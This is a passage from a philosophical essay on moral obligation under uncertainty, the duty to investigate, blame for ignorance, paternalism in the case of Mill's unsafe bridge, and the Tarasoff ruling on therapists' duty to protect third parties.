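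The objective view has more natural appeal, because people who learn new facts often say they were wrong about what they ought to do. But nobody has all the facts, and given James Lenman's argument about distant consequences, people may never know which act is best. G. E. Moore answered in 1912 that people can still be justified in saying they ought to do what is probably best. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply with the example of a driver at a blind country junction. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably best in light of all the facts, but the driver ought to slow down. If the only hazard were a puddle, the same odds would justify speeding. The driver therefore needs to know how bad a mistake would be, as well as which option is probably best.

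The miners case also raises a puzzle about logic. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, though plainly they ought to block neither. An objectivist can accept the conclusion. Kolodny and MacFarlane would rather give up *modus ponens*, the basic rule that lets us infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". They argue that the rule fails for some conditionals but that most everyday uses of it are still reliable.

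### Zimmerman's argument against the objective view

Zimmerman thinks Jill's case refutes the objective view. His argument has four premises:

1. A morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong overall.
2. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give drug B.
3. Jill knows that drug B is not her best option.
4. On the objective view, it is wrong to choose anything but the best option.

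If Jill accepted the objective view, she would believe that giving drug B was wrong. She would then refuse to give it, by premise 1, which contradicts premise 2. Zimmerman concludes that the objective view is false.

Zimmerman's argument depends on Jill knowing that drug B, the safe option, cannot be the best one, so an ordinary case of uncertainty would not support it. A review of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a doctor who doesn't know whether penicillin will cure a patient or poison him. If she withholds it, she may be doing what is objectively wrong, but she doesn't know that she is. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, points out that some moral theories don't allow for a second-best option. If an act is right only when it conforms to a certain rule, for example, every act that breaks the rule is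 simply wrong. Zimmerman's argument doesn't apply to an objective view of that kind, but this matters little when the aim is to prevent harm, because harms differ in size.

Some objectivists reply that Jill ought to give drug A, though she would be to blame if she did. Kiesewetter objects that this leaves her with no guidance. A rational doctor who believed that she ought not to give drug B would intend not to give it and end up risking John's life to clear up his skin.

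Peter Graham gives a better reply by rejecting premise 1. He argues that a conscientious person has to balance fulfilling her obligations against avoiding the worst kinds of wrongdoing. Jill can give drug B while believing that doing so is a minor wrong, because trying to do what is right would risk a terrible one. *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (Graham 2021) offers a broader, though tentative, defence of the objective view.

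Suppose an act is wrong to the extent that it falls short of the best option, which is worth 50. Drug B is certain to fall short by 10. Drugs A and C each have an even chance of falling short by nothing or by 150, an average of 75. Jill therefore minimizes her expected wrongdoing by giving drug B. But it would be odd for her to give John the drug while thinking she was doing something wrong.

Smith argues that if Graham's theory recommends different acts from Zimmerman's, its recommendations are implausible, and if it recommends the same ones, it is no serious challenge to Zimmerman. The figures above show how the two theories could always agree. An option's expected shortfall is 50 minus its expected value, so the option with the smallest shortfall is always the one with the highest expected value. Zimmerman thinks that he and Graham disagree only about terminology. But Graham can accept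 this agreement more easily than Smith suggests, because if his theory recommends drug B, Zimmerman was wrong to claim that a conscientious person could not hold the objective view and still give it.

### The doctor who cannot estimate the odds

Smith also rejects Zimmerman's argument, because she thinks it would defeat the prospective view as well. She imagines another doctor, Harry, whose patient Renee has a moderately serious tremor. Harry can do nothing, prescribe treatment F or prescribe treatment G. Any of the three might be followed by a cure. But Renee could lose the use of her right foot if he does nothing, her left hand if he prescribes F, or her right hand if he prescribes G. Smith assigns these worst outcomes values of −30, −110 and −160 respectively. Harry has no idea how likely any of the possible outcomes is. A reliable senior colleague then tells him that doing nothing does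 not have the highest expected value, but gives no figures.

Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing rather than risk Renee's hands. Harry would then be doing what he knew was wrong on the prospective view, just as Jill does on the objective view. Zimmerman's reasoning would therefore support *minimax*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, as the correct standard. Smith concludes that the argument is faulty and cannot establish any of these standards, because another case could defeat minimax in the same way.

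Harry's caution may be bad for Renee, however. Smith supposes that the colleague knows there is a 90% risk to the foot if Harry does nothing, but only a 1% risk to the left hand if he gives treatment F. The expected value of doing nothing is then −24, and that of treatment F is 7. Although Harry has good reason to be careful, he has a much better reason to ask his colleague for the numbers.

Zimmerman had already conceded in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* (2006) that there may be no very helpful answer for people who do not know what they ought to do. But he agrees with Smith about what a conscientious Harry would do, and he revised his theory to allow it. *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) made duty depend on the evidence available to the agent, though Zimmerman admitted he could say little about what "available" meant. *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014) makes duty depend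 only on evidence the agent has used to form justified beliefs about the odds.

The revision handles Harry's case, but it makes duties depend heavily on what people have thought about. The crossing warden who is reading messages has formed no belief about the van, so she seems to have no duty to shout, although the van is in plain view. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises similar problems. A man who borrows a book and forgets about it may no longer have a duty to return it. And if unconscious racial bias leads a jury to misjudge the evidence, it is unclear whether a defendant who has proved his innocence has a right to an acquittal.

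Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, defends the prospective view without relying on Zimmerman's premise about conscientious people. She accepts that Harry's case is a problem for any argument based on guidance, since an agent may be unable to work out what the prospective view requires. She argues instead that almost everyone agrees about Jill because a doctor should not take a large risk of killing a patient to cure a rash, so morality already includes some guidance about risk.

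Mason bases duty on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would believe, without expecting exceptional reasoning. This is close to foreseeability, and it gives a better answer about the warden, because a reasonable warden would have been watching the road. Mason accepts that people who cannot work out what a reasonable person would do need a further, subjective "ought".

### Advice from someone who knows more

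Suppose Jill is about to give drug B when a colleague who knows that drug A is the cure tells her she ought to give drug A instead. This advice is good and seems true. But if Jill's duty depends on her own evidence, she was right that she ought to give drug B, and the colleague is mistaken.

Graham uses a similar case to argue for the objective view. In it, he has promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m., and all his evidence indicates that it is not yet six. Someone who knows it is six tells him he is obliged to turn on the light. Graham thinks this statement is true and that no plausible theory based on his beliefs or evidence can explain why. Mason replies that Graham has assumed what he needs to prove. On her account, the adviser's statement is short for "the evidence from my point of view points to" turning on the light. The natural response is to ask the adviser what the evidence is.

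But if each speaker refers only to their own evidence, the adviser and the person advised never really disagree. Kolodny and MacFarlane compare them to a person in Miami who says it is warm here and a person in Anchorage who says it is not.

Kiesewetter tries to preserve the disagreement by holding that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she will have when she acts, rather than the evidence she has when she first makes up her mind. By the time she acts, the colleague will have told her about drug A. The advice is therefore true when the colleague gives it, partly because giving it changes her evidence.

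On this view, Jill ought to give drug B if the colleague is too far away for her to hear, or if she has good reason to distrust the colleague. If her distrust is unreasonable, she ought to give drug A, because the evidence was available to her and she dismissed it. A colleague who deliberately kept quiet could even say, correctly, that Jill ought to give drug B. Kiesewetter considers that remark misleading but not false, which seems right. Jill would have done nothing wrong, but the colleague would have wrongly let John go without a complete cure when a few words could have given him one.

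### The duty to find out

Kiesewetter has to explain why Jill should look for more evidence. If her duty tomorrow depends on whatever evidence she has tomorrow, she can do her duty without spending tonight in the library. She could even simplify her decision by destroying some of the evidence. Kiesewetter therefore adds that her duty tomorrow depends on the evidence she *would* have if she looked for it as she ought to from now on. How she ought to look depends on what she already knows. If her evidence points to the medical journals, she ought to read them, but she has no duty to telephone a former colleague who, unknown to her, made the relevant discovery last week. The same reasoning excuses the office worker who could have opened the traffic camera feed but had no reason to.

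On the prospective view, checking is another option with an expected value, which the miners' rescuers can work out by comparing the expected deaths with and without a check. Without one, they block neither shaft and one miner dies. If they could find out for certain where the miners were, they would block the right shaft and nobody would die, so a perfect check would save one life.

A fairly reliable check may be useless. Suppose the rescuers shout down and the echo seems to come from the correct shaft 80% of the time. They will be only 80% sure that the miners are in the shaft it indicates, and they need to be more than 90% sure before they block that shaft. They will therefore leave both shafts open whatever they hear.

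| How often the check is right | Best choice afterwards | Expected deaths | Lives saved by checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Block neither | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | Block the shaft it indicates | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | Block the shaft it indicates | 0 | 1 |

Checking may also do harm. If the only way to be certain is for a rescuer to climb down at a 5% risk of death, the check is worth 0.95 lives instead of one. Delay does no extra harm in this case, because if the water arrives before the rescuers have finished, the result is the same as if they had blocked neither shaft. But a helper on the pavement who takes another look at the van may miss the only second when a shout would work. In Jill's case, knowing which drug is the cure would raise the expected value of her choice from 40 to 50, so she should look into it only if the delay does John less than 10 units of harm.

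If duties depend only on beliefs, it is harder to explain why anyone has to investigate. People who remain ignorant can do their duty by acting on the beliefs they have, just as people who investigate can by acting on their new ones. Smith (2014) made this an objection to belief-based theories of duty. Swenson (2016) sets out the objection and tries to answer it in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*.

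In Smith's example, Claire, a manager, must lay off one of two employees. Justice requires her to lay off the one she believes is less productive. If she has no belief about that, she should lay off Max, who she believes joined more recently. She knows that she could find out who is less productive, and intuitively she ought to. A belief-based theory could produce this result by giving more weight to the duty she would fulfil after checking, for example 2 points, compared with 1 for laying off Max as the newer employee.

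Smith argues that counting those points is unjustified. She compares Claire to Devon, who has been asked by his friend Kate to promise to feed her cat while she is away, and by another friend, Fred, to promise to feed his goldfish. Kate and Fred could each easily find someone else. Breaking the promise about the cat would be worse, but this gives Devon no reason to make that promise rather than the other. Smith concludes that breaking a promise counts against a person, but keeping one earns no points. If the same is true of the duties Claire creates for herself by learning more, both of her options score zero and she has no duty to find out.

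Swenson replies that each duty has an ideal, and often a second-best act for people who cannot achieve it. Laying off Max is only second best, and something about it is regrettable. Devon has nothing to regret if he promises to feed the goldfish and does so, because the ideal is to keep whatever promises he has made. The theory can therefore give Claire's informed choice more points without implying that people should make weightier promises.

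This is a reasonable way to distinguish Claire from Devon, but it explains little about why people have to inquire. Swenson says that when someone clearly has a duty to gather information, that is itself evidence for assigning the points so that they produce the duty. The reply also depends on Claire's belief that checking will help. The warden has no such belief about looking up from her phone, so a duty based on her beliefs will not require her to look up, even though people like her are the ones for whom a duty to find out is needed.

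### When ignorance excuses

Someone can fail in a duty without being to blame. Smith illustrates this in *Subjective Rightness* with security guards who have to evacuate a skyscraper after a plane crashes into it. Tom reasonably believes the lifts will fail, so he sends people down the stairs. The building collapses before they get out, although the lifts would have saved them. He did the wrong thing in light of the facts, but he is not to blame. Joan also believes the lifts will fail, but sends her ex-husband's colleagues into them because of a grudge against him. They survive, and would have died on the stairs. She is to blame, even though she did the right thing in light of the facts.

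A third guard, Pete, thinks there is an 80% chance that the lifts will fail and a 50% chance that the stairs will take too long. He chooses the stairs, and everyone dies. Unlike Tom, Pete cannot say he believed he was saving everyone. Smith argues that to explain why Pete is blameless, we must judge what was wise given his beliefs, not only what was best in fact.

Zimmerman separates duty from blame differently. He holds that duty depends on evidence but blame depends on what a person believes, so someone who misreads the evidence can do wrong blamelessly. He argues that blame for ignorance must trace back to a knowing wrong, which would excuse John at the treadmill in most circumstances. His reason is that people cannot simply decide what to believe, so any control the warden had over her ignorance of the van came through something she did or failed to do earlier, such as taking out her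 phone. Smith calls an act that leaves someone ignorant in this way a "benighting act". If the warden knew that she should not read messages on duty, Zimmerman can blame her. He grants that how often ignorance begins with a knowing wrong is an empirical question, and he does not try to prove that it is rare.

How many people the argument excuses depends partly on what counts as awareness. Some philosophers require a conscious thought at the time. Others think a belief can be enough even if the person isn't thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this view with a babysitter who knows about an infant's allergy but does not think of it when feeding the child the wrong food. If only conscious thoughts counted, people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing.

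A rival view, which George Sher calls "responsibility without awareness", does not require awareness for blame. It holds that the warden is to blame if she was able to notice the van and could reasonably have been expected to, even if she never knowingly did anything wrong.

The two views differ if the warden has no phone and her mind wanders. Zimmerman may then have no earlier choice to trace the blame to. It still seems fair to criticise her, because watching for vans is her job and she has spotted them many times. But her record shows only that she can usually notice a van. Zimmerman could fairly ask what she should have done differently at that moment, since a person whose mind has wandered does not know that she needs to bring it back. Defenders of the rival view have to explain how she could have noticed the van on this occasion, and courts face a similar difficulty in deciding what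 a professional should have known.

The warden's employer, by contrast, knows that attention lapses on a long shift and can plan for it with shorter shifts or a second warden. If the employer wrongly does nothing despite knowing this, even Zimmerman could trace some of the blame for a missed van to that decision.

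## Mill's unsafe bridge and the person who walks into danger

The trapped miners want to get out and Jill's patient wants to be cured, so their rescuers don't have to ask whether they want help. Other people walk into danger because they don't know about it or because they have decided to take the risk. John Stuart Mill discussed both kinds of people in *On Liberty* (1859), while considering how far anyone may restrict liberty to prevent crimes and accidents.

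Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. A public officer "or any one else" may seize that person and turn them back, on three conditions:

- Someone has already "ascertained" that the bridge is unsafe. A passer-by's hunch about some loose boards would not be enough.
- There is no time to warn the person, so force replaces a warning that the passer-by cannot give.
- The person "does not desire to fall into the river". Mill defines liberty here as doing what one desires, so he thinks turning the person back does not really infringe it.

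When there is "not a certainty, but only a danger of mischief", Mill says others should warn the person crossing but not use force, because only that person can judge whether their reason for crossing justifies the risk. He makes exceptions for children, delirious people, and people too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

Suppose a bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing each time someone crosses it. Any engineer would call it unsafe, and there is a 64% chance that it will fall by the twentieth crossing (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Yet no single walker is certain to fall, so under Mill's rules a passer-by may only warn them. Mill does not say what the passer-by should do if there is no time to warn them.

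Mill applied the same reasoning to poisons. He thought the law could make sellers label them, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that a drug is poisonous. But he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He preferred to have sellers record each buyer's name and purpose, which would hardly trouble honest customers but would make a poisoner easier to catch. He was wary of prevention in general because almost any ordinary freedom makes some crime easier, so governments could use prevention as an excuse to restrict nearly anything.

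### What the walker knows and wants

Before stopping an adult from crossing Mill's unsafe bridge, a passer-by may need to know whether that person has accepted the risk, which someone who sees a child drowning doesn't need to ask. Two adults may have exactly the same chance of falling, but the passer-by may be entitled to seize only the one who thinks the bridge is sound, and not the one who has read a warning notice and is crossing anyway because her daughter is ill on the far side. The passer-by can't tell which of them has accepted the risk by inspecting the bridge.

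Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, lists five things to consider before taking a risk: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the risk is to achieve its goal, how much that goal matters, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. An engineer could estimate the chance of collapse, and a local might know of another bridge upstream. But a stranger can't easily judge how much the goal matters to the person taking the risk, so a passer-by using the break-even formula would have to guess what the crossing was worth to the walker. Feinberg gives the example of a heart patient who keeps working hard in the hope of achieving something important, which may be just as reasonable as retiring to a quieter and probably longer life.

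### Stopping someone to find out

Dworkin's *Paternalism* defines paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty solely for that person's own good. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are not sufficiently voluntary, such as those made in ignorance. Hard paternalism protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices. Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism.

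For Feinberg, a choice is fully voluntary when the person knows the relevant facts, is not coerced, and has nothing such as drink or strong emotion impairing their judgement. Most choices fall somewhat short of this. At the other extreme, someone who sprinkles arsenic on their eggs believing it is salt has not chosen to eat poison, just as a walker who thinks the bridge is safe has not chosen to fall.

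Feinberg points out that the officer in Mill's example cannot be sure what the walker wants. The man might intend to fall, or be willing to risk it for some other purpose. Feinberg thinks the officer may still stop him, since most people do not want to run such risks. But the officer must let him go if the man hears the warning and still wants to cross. Feinberg concludes more generally that the state may prevent people from harming themselves when their choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or may stop them temporarily if that is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary.

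The temporary stop resembles a doctor's test before treatment, because it imposes a small burden to gain information that could change the decision. The officer's evidence can justify the stop even if the man turns out to have known everything about the bridge.

How long a person should be stopped depends on how strange their choice is. If a policeman sees a man about to chop off his own hand, Feinberg would let the policeman use force to stop him, then require evidence before an official tribunal that the man was calm, competent and free. The tribunal would decide whether the choice was really his, not whether it was wise. But Feinberg would let a drunk walk home along a safe street, because impaired judgement justifies interference only when there is also a danger.

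Feinberg finds it harder to decide about a patient who asks for a harmful drug and says the pleasure is worth the risk. If the drug gives an hour's mild euphoria followed by a painful death, he would presume that the choice is not voluntary. If it resembles tobacco, which may take decades to kill, he would let the patient choose, because many rational people take such risks. He thinks the state could constantly remind smokers of the dangers, and perhaps tax cigarettes, but should not ban them.

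In a note to *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg says he prefers to read Mill as defending an absolute right to choose for oneself, including a right to be wrong. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) quotes his later statement that "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept". If so, the state may not override a competent person's voluntary choice about their own life, however great the harm or slight the coercion. Feinberg did think a choice must be more voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse. The size of the harm therefore affects whether a choice is voluntary enough, but cannot justify overriding a choice that is. Whether the state may intervene then depends largely on a threshold of voluntariness, which Szerletics argues in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity* nobody can set objectively.

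Jason Hanna, who defends paternalism, raises another problem. Feinberg would not make motorcyclists wear helmets, but would let the state make them take a safety course before deciding whether to wear one. Hanna argues that if the course is justified because it benefits riders who don't want to take it, Feinberg has accepted hard paternalism, and if that benefit is not a good enough reason, the course wrongly restricts them. The same objection applies to stopping a walker who already knows the bridge is unsafe. Feinberg can reply that the officer has no other way to find out in time whether the walker knows. This is a good defence of a brief stop, but a weaker one of a compulsory course for riders who could easily prove that they know the risks.

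### Arneson's case for hard paternalism

Arneson argues in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that the case against hard paternalism fails. The right to be left alone protects people's interest in running their own lives, but some restrictions barely affect that interest. A seat belt law restricts people far less than a religious government that dictates how they live. Arneson thinks it is "fanaticism" to insist on the right when a slight restriction would prevent an enormous harm.

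Arneson discusses laws that require people to wear bright red clothing in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg looked for reasons for such laws that were not hard paternalism. For example, some people would not think about the danger, hospitals would have to treat those who were shot, and hunters would suffer from having shot someone. Arneson imagines a place where none of these reasons applies, because everyone knows the danger, people without red clothing have to buy insurance, and hunters feel no guilt. He still thinks the law is obviously sensible there, because it protects people from their own serious imprudence.

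Arneson also objects that choosing voluntarily does not reliably make a life go well. Some people have little ability to make good choices, through no fault of their own, and they tend to be worse off already. A ban on hard paternalism benefits people who choose well and leaves the others to suffer from their mistakes. This is a serious objection to Feinberg's position, but it gives more support to rules that officials can apply competently than to intervention by a passer-by at a bridge, who has no special ability to tell who chooses badly.

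Arneson once held nearly the opposite view. In *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), he defended Mill's absolute ban on paternalism and called Feinberg's rule about temporary intervention a "very severe hedging" of that ban. He later wrote that his defence had been neither very consistent nor very successful.

The best reply to Arneson comes from Cohen's review of Hanna's book *In Our Best Interest*. Cohen suggests that we may treat people only in ways they can reasonably accept, and takes from William Glod the example of a reasonable person who does not want to fail but would rather be free to make her own mistakes than have others prevent them. If she thinks her own welfare never entitles others to override her choices, she can reasonably object even to interference that succeeds and burdens her very little.

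This explains what is wrong with interference that leaves a person better off, but it doesn't establish an absolute ban. Someone else might reasonably want strangers to grab her whenever she was about to do something foolish and fatal. Arneson can also accept that people have a right to make their own mistakes, since he denies only that this right always outweighs their good. Cohen's reply is strongest when the helper knows the person understands the danger and does not want to be stopped.

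### Whether Mill thought people had to intervene

In the bridge passage, Mill says what passers-by *may* do. Saunders explains this permission in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle* by arguing that Mill should have allowed interference only to prevent non-consensual harm. A walker who does not know about the danger has not consented to falling, so others may restrain her long enough to warn her. If she then decides to cross, she has consented, and they may no longer use force. Saunders's principle permits them to intervene before she knows but does not require it. He adds that they may need better evidence of consent when the risk is greater.

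Saunders notes that some people may hate interference so much that they would rather fall than have someone grab them. He also suggests that others could perhaps treat a walker as having consented if her ignorance was her own fault. That seems harsh if all she did was walk past a notice without reading it.

In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill does say that society may compel people to prevent harm, for example by saving someone's life or giving evidence in court. He adds that society should be more cautious about compelling people to prevent harm than about punishing them for causing it.

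Scholars disagree about how these duties fit Mill's principle that society may use force against competent adults only to prevent harm to others. D. G. Brown thinks Mill would allow force only against people whose conduct causes harm. David Lyons thinks he would allow it whenever it prevents harm, even if the person it restricts has caused none. Compulsory rescue fits Lyons's interpretation easily, but it fits Brown's only if a bystander who does nothing causes the drowning. Mill seems to have believed this, though many people would deny it.

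In *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Saunders examines the evidence in response to Mark Tunick, who supports Brown's interpretation. Mill says that each person must bear a share of the "labours and sacrifices" of defending society and its members from injury. He would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, although thieves are more directly responsible for any thefts that follow. In an 1868 letter, he called for more effort against receivers of stolen goods, because there could be no professional thieves without them.

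Tunick relies on Mill's evidence to a Royal Commission on laws to control sexually transmitted disease. Mill objected to the compulsory examination of prostitutes and said that their clients were the ones who infected innocent people. Saunders replies that Mill objected to singling out the women and was willing to consider examining both groups.

Saunders concludes that Mill did not limit interference to people who directly cause harm, but he does not claim to have proved Lyons right. Unlike receivers of stolen goods, who contribute to theft, a passer-by has done nothing to bring the walker to the bridge, so the best evidence that Mill would require the passer-by to help is Mill's explicit statement about saving lives. The drunk policeman is more relevant to what people must be able to notice. Like the crossing warden reading messages, he can be at fault without foreseeing any particular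 harm, because his job is to watch for it.

### One bridge, four situations

Suppose a walker is approaching a footbridge over a deep river, and a farmer nearby knows what condition it is in. She would almost certainly die if it collapsed. The four philosophers do not discuss all of these situations, but their principles suggest what they would let the farmer do:

| Situation | Mill | Feinberg | Saunders | Arneson |
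|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain collapse, no time to warn | Seize her | Seize her | Seize her | Seize her |
| Certain collapse, time to warn | Warn her | Warn her, then hold her if her choice may not be voluntary | Warn her, then hold her if her consent is in doubt | Warn her, then stop her if she has no good reason to go on |
| 5% chance of collapse, unknown to her | Warn her | Warn her, or hold her briefly if there is no time | Warn her, or hold her briefly if there is no time | Warn her, or hold her if that does more good than harm |
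| 5% chance of collapse, known to her | Let her cross | Let her cross | Let her cross | Stop her if her reason is trivial |

If the bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn her, Mill's remark about saving lives suggests that the farmer must seize her if he can do so safely. Feinberg and Saunders discuss only whether he may seize her. Arneson thinks that even hard paternalism is sometimes a duty, so he would have little reason to excuse a farmer who let her fall by mistake.

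If there is time, Mill would require only a warning. He does not say in the bridge passage what the farmer should do if she hears the warning and still walks toward certain death. But he says elsewhere that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason for force, so the farmer would have to let her go once he was sure she understood and was thinking clearly. Feinberg would presume that she was not thinking clearly, and would let the farmer hold her until someone could find out whether she was. Arneson imagines a healthy young man who wants to die because of a disappointment he knows he will get over, and rejects Feinberg's conclusion that others must not stop him if his choice is voluntary. In such a case, Arneson might require the farmer to use force. He takes a different view of people dying in severe pain that drugs cannot relieve.

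The farmer should still warn her of a 5% risk that she does not know about. Mill would presumably require this, because a warning is an easy way to help save a life. If she is about to step onto the bridge and cannot hear the farmer, Mill's rule seems to forbid him to hold her back. That is hard to accept, since she has not decided that the crossing is worth the risk. Feinberg's and Saunders's principles are better here because they let the farmer hold her back just long enough to explain. If she were a small child, Mill would let him hold her back and would not require him to release her after a warning.

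Now suppose she knows about the 5% risk and is taking medicine to a friend across the river. All four would let her cross, including Arneson, who objects only to imprudence that brings no compensating benefit to others. If she were crossing for a bet, Arneson might permit or even require the farmer to stop her. The others would let the farmer argue with her but not restrain her. If she had a good reason to cross, none of the four would require the farmer to do more than warn her.

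The farmer may not know that she has read the notice or why she is crossing. If he stops everyone who approaches the bridge, he will stop some who have good reasons to cross, as the simulated robot discussed below blocks people whose goals are safe. While she is still on the bank, he can ask what she knows and where she is going, though she does not have to answer.

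## The Tarasoff case and the therapist's duty to foresee violence

The farmer at the bridge can speak to the person in danger, but a psychotherapist may learn of a danger to someone who has never visited the clinic, from a patient who expects the conversation to stay private. Tarasoff, the leading legal case on what the therapist must then do, began with a student at the University of California, Berkeley.

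Prosenjit Poddar arrived there in 1967. Daley (1975) recounts in *Tarasoff and the Psychotherapist's Duty to Warn* that Poddar met Tatiana Tarasoff at folk dancing classes, fell in love with her, and became severely depressed when she told him she did not feel the same way. In June 1969 he went to the university's Cowell Memorial Hospital, which referred him to the psychologist Lawrence Moore.

Poddar told Moore that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but her parents later alleged in their complaint that she was easy to identify. On 20 August, after seven sessions, Moore wrote to the campus police that Poddar was "a danger to the welfare of other people and himself" and asked for help committing him for observation. He also mentioned that Poddar seemed quite rational at times.

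The officers who picked Poddar up found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, and told staff to destroy Moore's notes and not to detain Poddar. Poddar stopped going to therapy, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. He persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home. On 27 October, shortly after she returned, he went to her house and killed her.

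Moore had unusually good foresight. He thought the danger was serious, he knew roughly when it would come, and he could have worked out whom it threatened. But the one remedy he tried failed, and his superior ruled out trying it again.

### "Determines, or should determine"

Tarasoff's parents sued the therapists, the police and the university. The trial court dismissed the case, so the appeal judges only had to decide whether the parents could sue if their allegations were true.

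In December 1974, the California Supreme Court's first ruling in *Tarasoff v. The Regents of the University of California* gave therapists a duty to warn. It also allowed a claim against the police, because the failed detention might have driven Poddar out of treatment that could have changed his mind. According to *Back to the Past in California* (Weinstock, Vari et al., 2006), the American Psychiatric Association asked for a rehearing, arguing that therapists are poor at predicting violence, and the court took the rare step of granting one.

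In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court replaced the duty to warn with a broader duty to protect. Justice Tobriner wrote for the majority that the duty arises when a therapist concludes, or by the profession's standards "should determine", that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim, telling the police, or taking other steps, depending on the case.

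Foresight alone was not enough to create this duty. In general, American law does not require people to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, and the majority held that a therapist's relationship with a patient was one. A neighbour who had overheard Poddar's threat and believed it would have known as much as Moore but would have had no legal duty to act. The majority dismissed the claim against the police for the same reason, although Moore had written to them about the danger. (European human rights law can require the police to act in such a case, as the Osman case below illustrates.)

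The words "should determine" extend the duty to therapists who never recognised the danger. The majority required therapists to use the skill and care ordinarily found in their profession, not to predict perfectly. A therapist may choose among reasonable professional opinions, and proof in hindsight that the therapist judged wrongly does not establish negligence. This standard is close to the reasonable-person standard that Mason proposes for moral duties.

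The therapists also argued that they should have to warn only when they know who the victim is. The majority replied that requiring a therapist to question the patient or investigate would sometimes be unreasonable, but that in other cases "a moment's reflection" would reveal the victim's identity. The duty to protect therefore includes a small duty to work out who the victim is.

### The majority's answer to bad predictions

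The American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists predict far too much violence and are wrong more often than they are right. The majority accepted that prediction was difficult but thought the duty could still apply, because a warning does much less harm than locking someone up. A year earlier, in *People v. Burnick*, the same court had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender, but a warning does not take away the patient's liberty. The majority concluded that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save.

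The break-even probability rests on the idea that a less burdensome remedy is worth using on weaker evidence. The majority gave the example of a patient who expects to try to assassinate the President. Nobody would excuse a therapist for keeping quiet on the grounds that such predictions are unreliable.

But the majority also wrote that patients carry out few of their threats, and that therapists should not routinely reveal them. A therapist therefore has to warn about some unlikely attacks and keep quiet about others, and the majority did not say how probable an attack must be before a warning is required. The assassination example is little help, since a patient who expects to carry out a plan is much more dangerous than one who voices an angry fantasy.

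### Mosk and Clark

Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because Moore had actually predicted that Poddar would kill. The majority's rule also covered violence that a therapist should have predicted, which Mosk thought took the law "from the world of reality into the wonderland of clairvoyance". He asked what professional standard a therapist could fail to meet if psychiatrists cannot reliably foresee violence, and he would have removed that part of the rule.

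Mosk's objection is sound if the standard concerns the prediction itself. If therapists are usually wrong about who will be violent, they cannot blame a colleague for guessing differently. But a standard can also concern how therapists reach their judgement. They can ask a patient who mentions killing someone whether he has a weapon or a plan, and read his records. A therapist who does neither has been careless, even if nobody could have confidently predicted the result. Under Mosk's rule, that therapist would have no duty to the victim because he never predicted violence.

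Justice Clark, joined by Justice McComb, would have imposed no duty to warn. He argued that the legislature had already settled the matter in a 1967 reform of mental health law, in force from 1969, which made treatment records confidential with only a few exceptions. He also expected a duty to warn to cause "a net increase in violence" because some potentially violent people would avoid treatment, those who came would hide their violent thoughts, and a therapist who broke a confidence would destroy the trust that made treatment work.

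The majority called such forecasts speculative. It pointed out that psychiatrists had predicted similar damage from an earlier ruling on confidentiality, which did not seem to have happened. Later research suggests that the harm to trust depends partly on how a therapist gives the warning. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, cite evidence that warnings helped the relationship or did not affect it when therapists discussed them with the patient first, and harmed it when they did not. That evidence comes from therapists' reports, though, and does not cover people who never sought treatment.

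Clark cited the cases of 989 patients to show how badly psychiatrists predict violence. Psychiatrists had judged these patients too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals, but a Supreme Court decision forced the state to move them there anyway. Within a year, only 7 of them (0.7%) had done or threatened anything serious enough to require their return to maximum security.

That is strong evidence that the patients did not need maximum security. It is weaker evidence about how they would have behaved as outpatients like Poddar, with no ward staff watching them, because only a fifth had returned to the community by the end of the year, and more than half had agreed to stay in hospital as voluntary patients.

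### A threat the patient has communicated

In 1983, California's Supreme Court extended the duty to people close to the intended victim, in a case about a child who was sitting beside his mother when a patient shot her. Therapists asked the legislature for relief, and in 1985 it passed section 43.92 of the Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 1986. The section bars suits against psychotherapists for failing to predict a patient's violence, or to protect people from it, unless the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence" to the therapist and the intended victim can reasonably be identified.

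The therapist no longer has to infer danger from a patient's history or state of mind. An early draft of the law said "actual" threat, but legislators changed "actual" to "serious" after the Attorney General pointed out that a believable threat may be conditional, such as a threat to kill someone if something happens.

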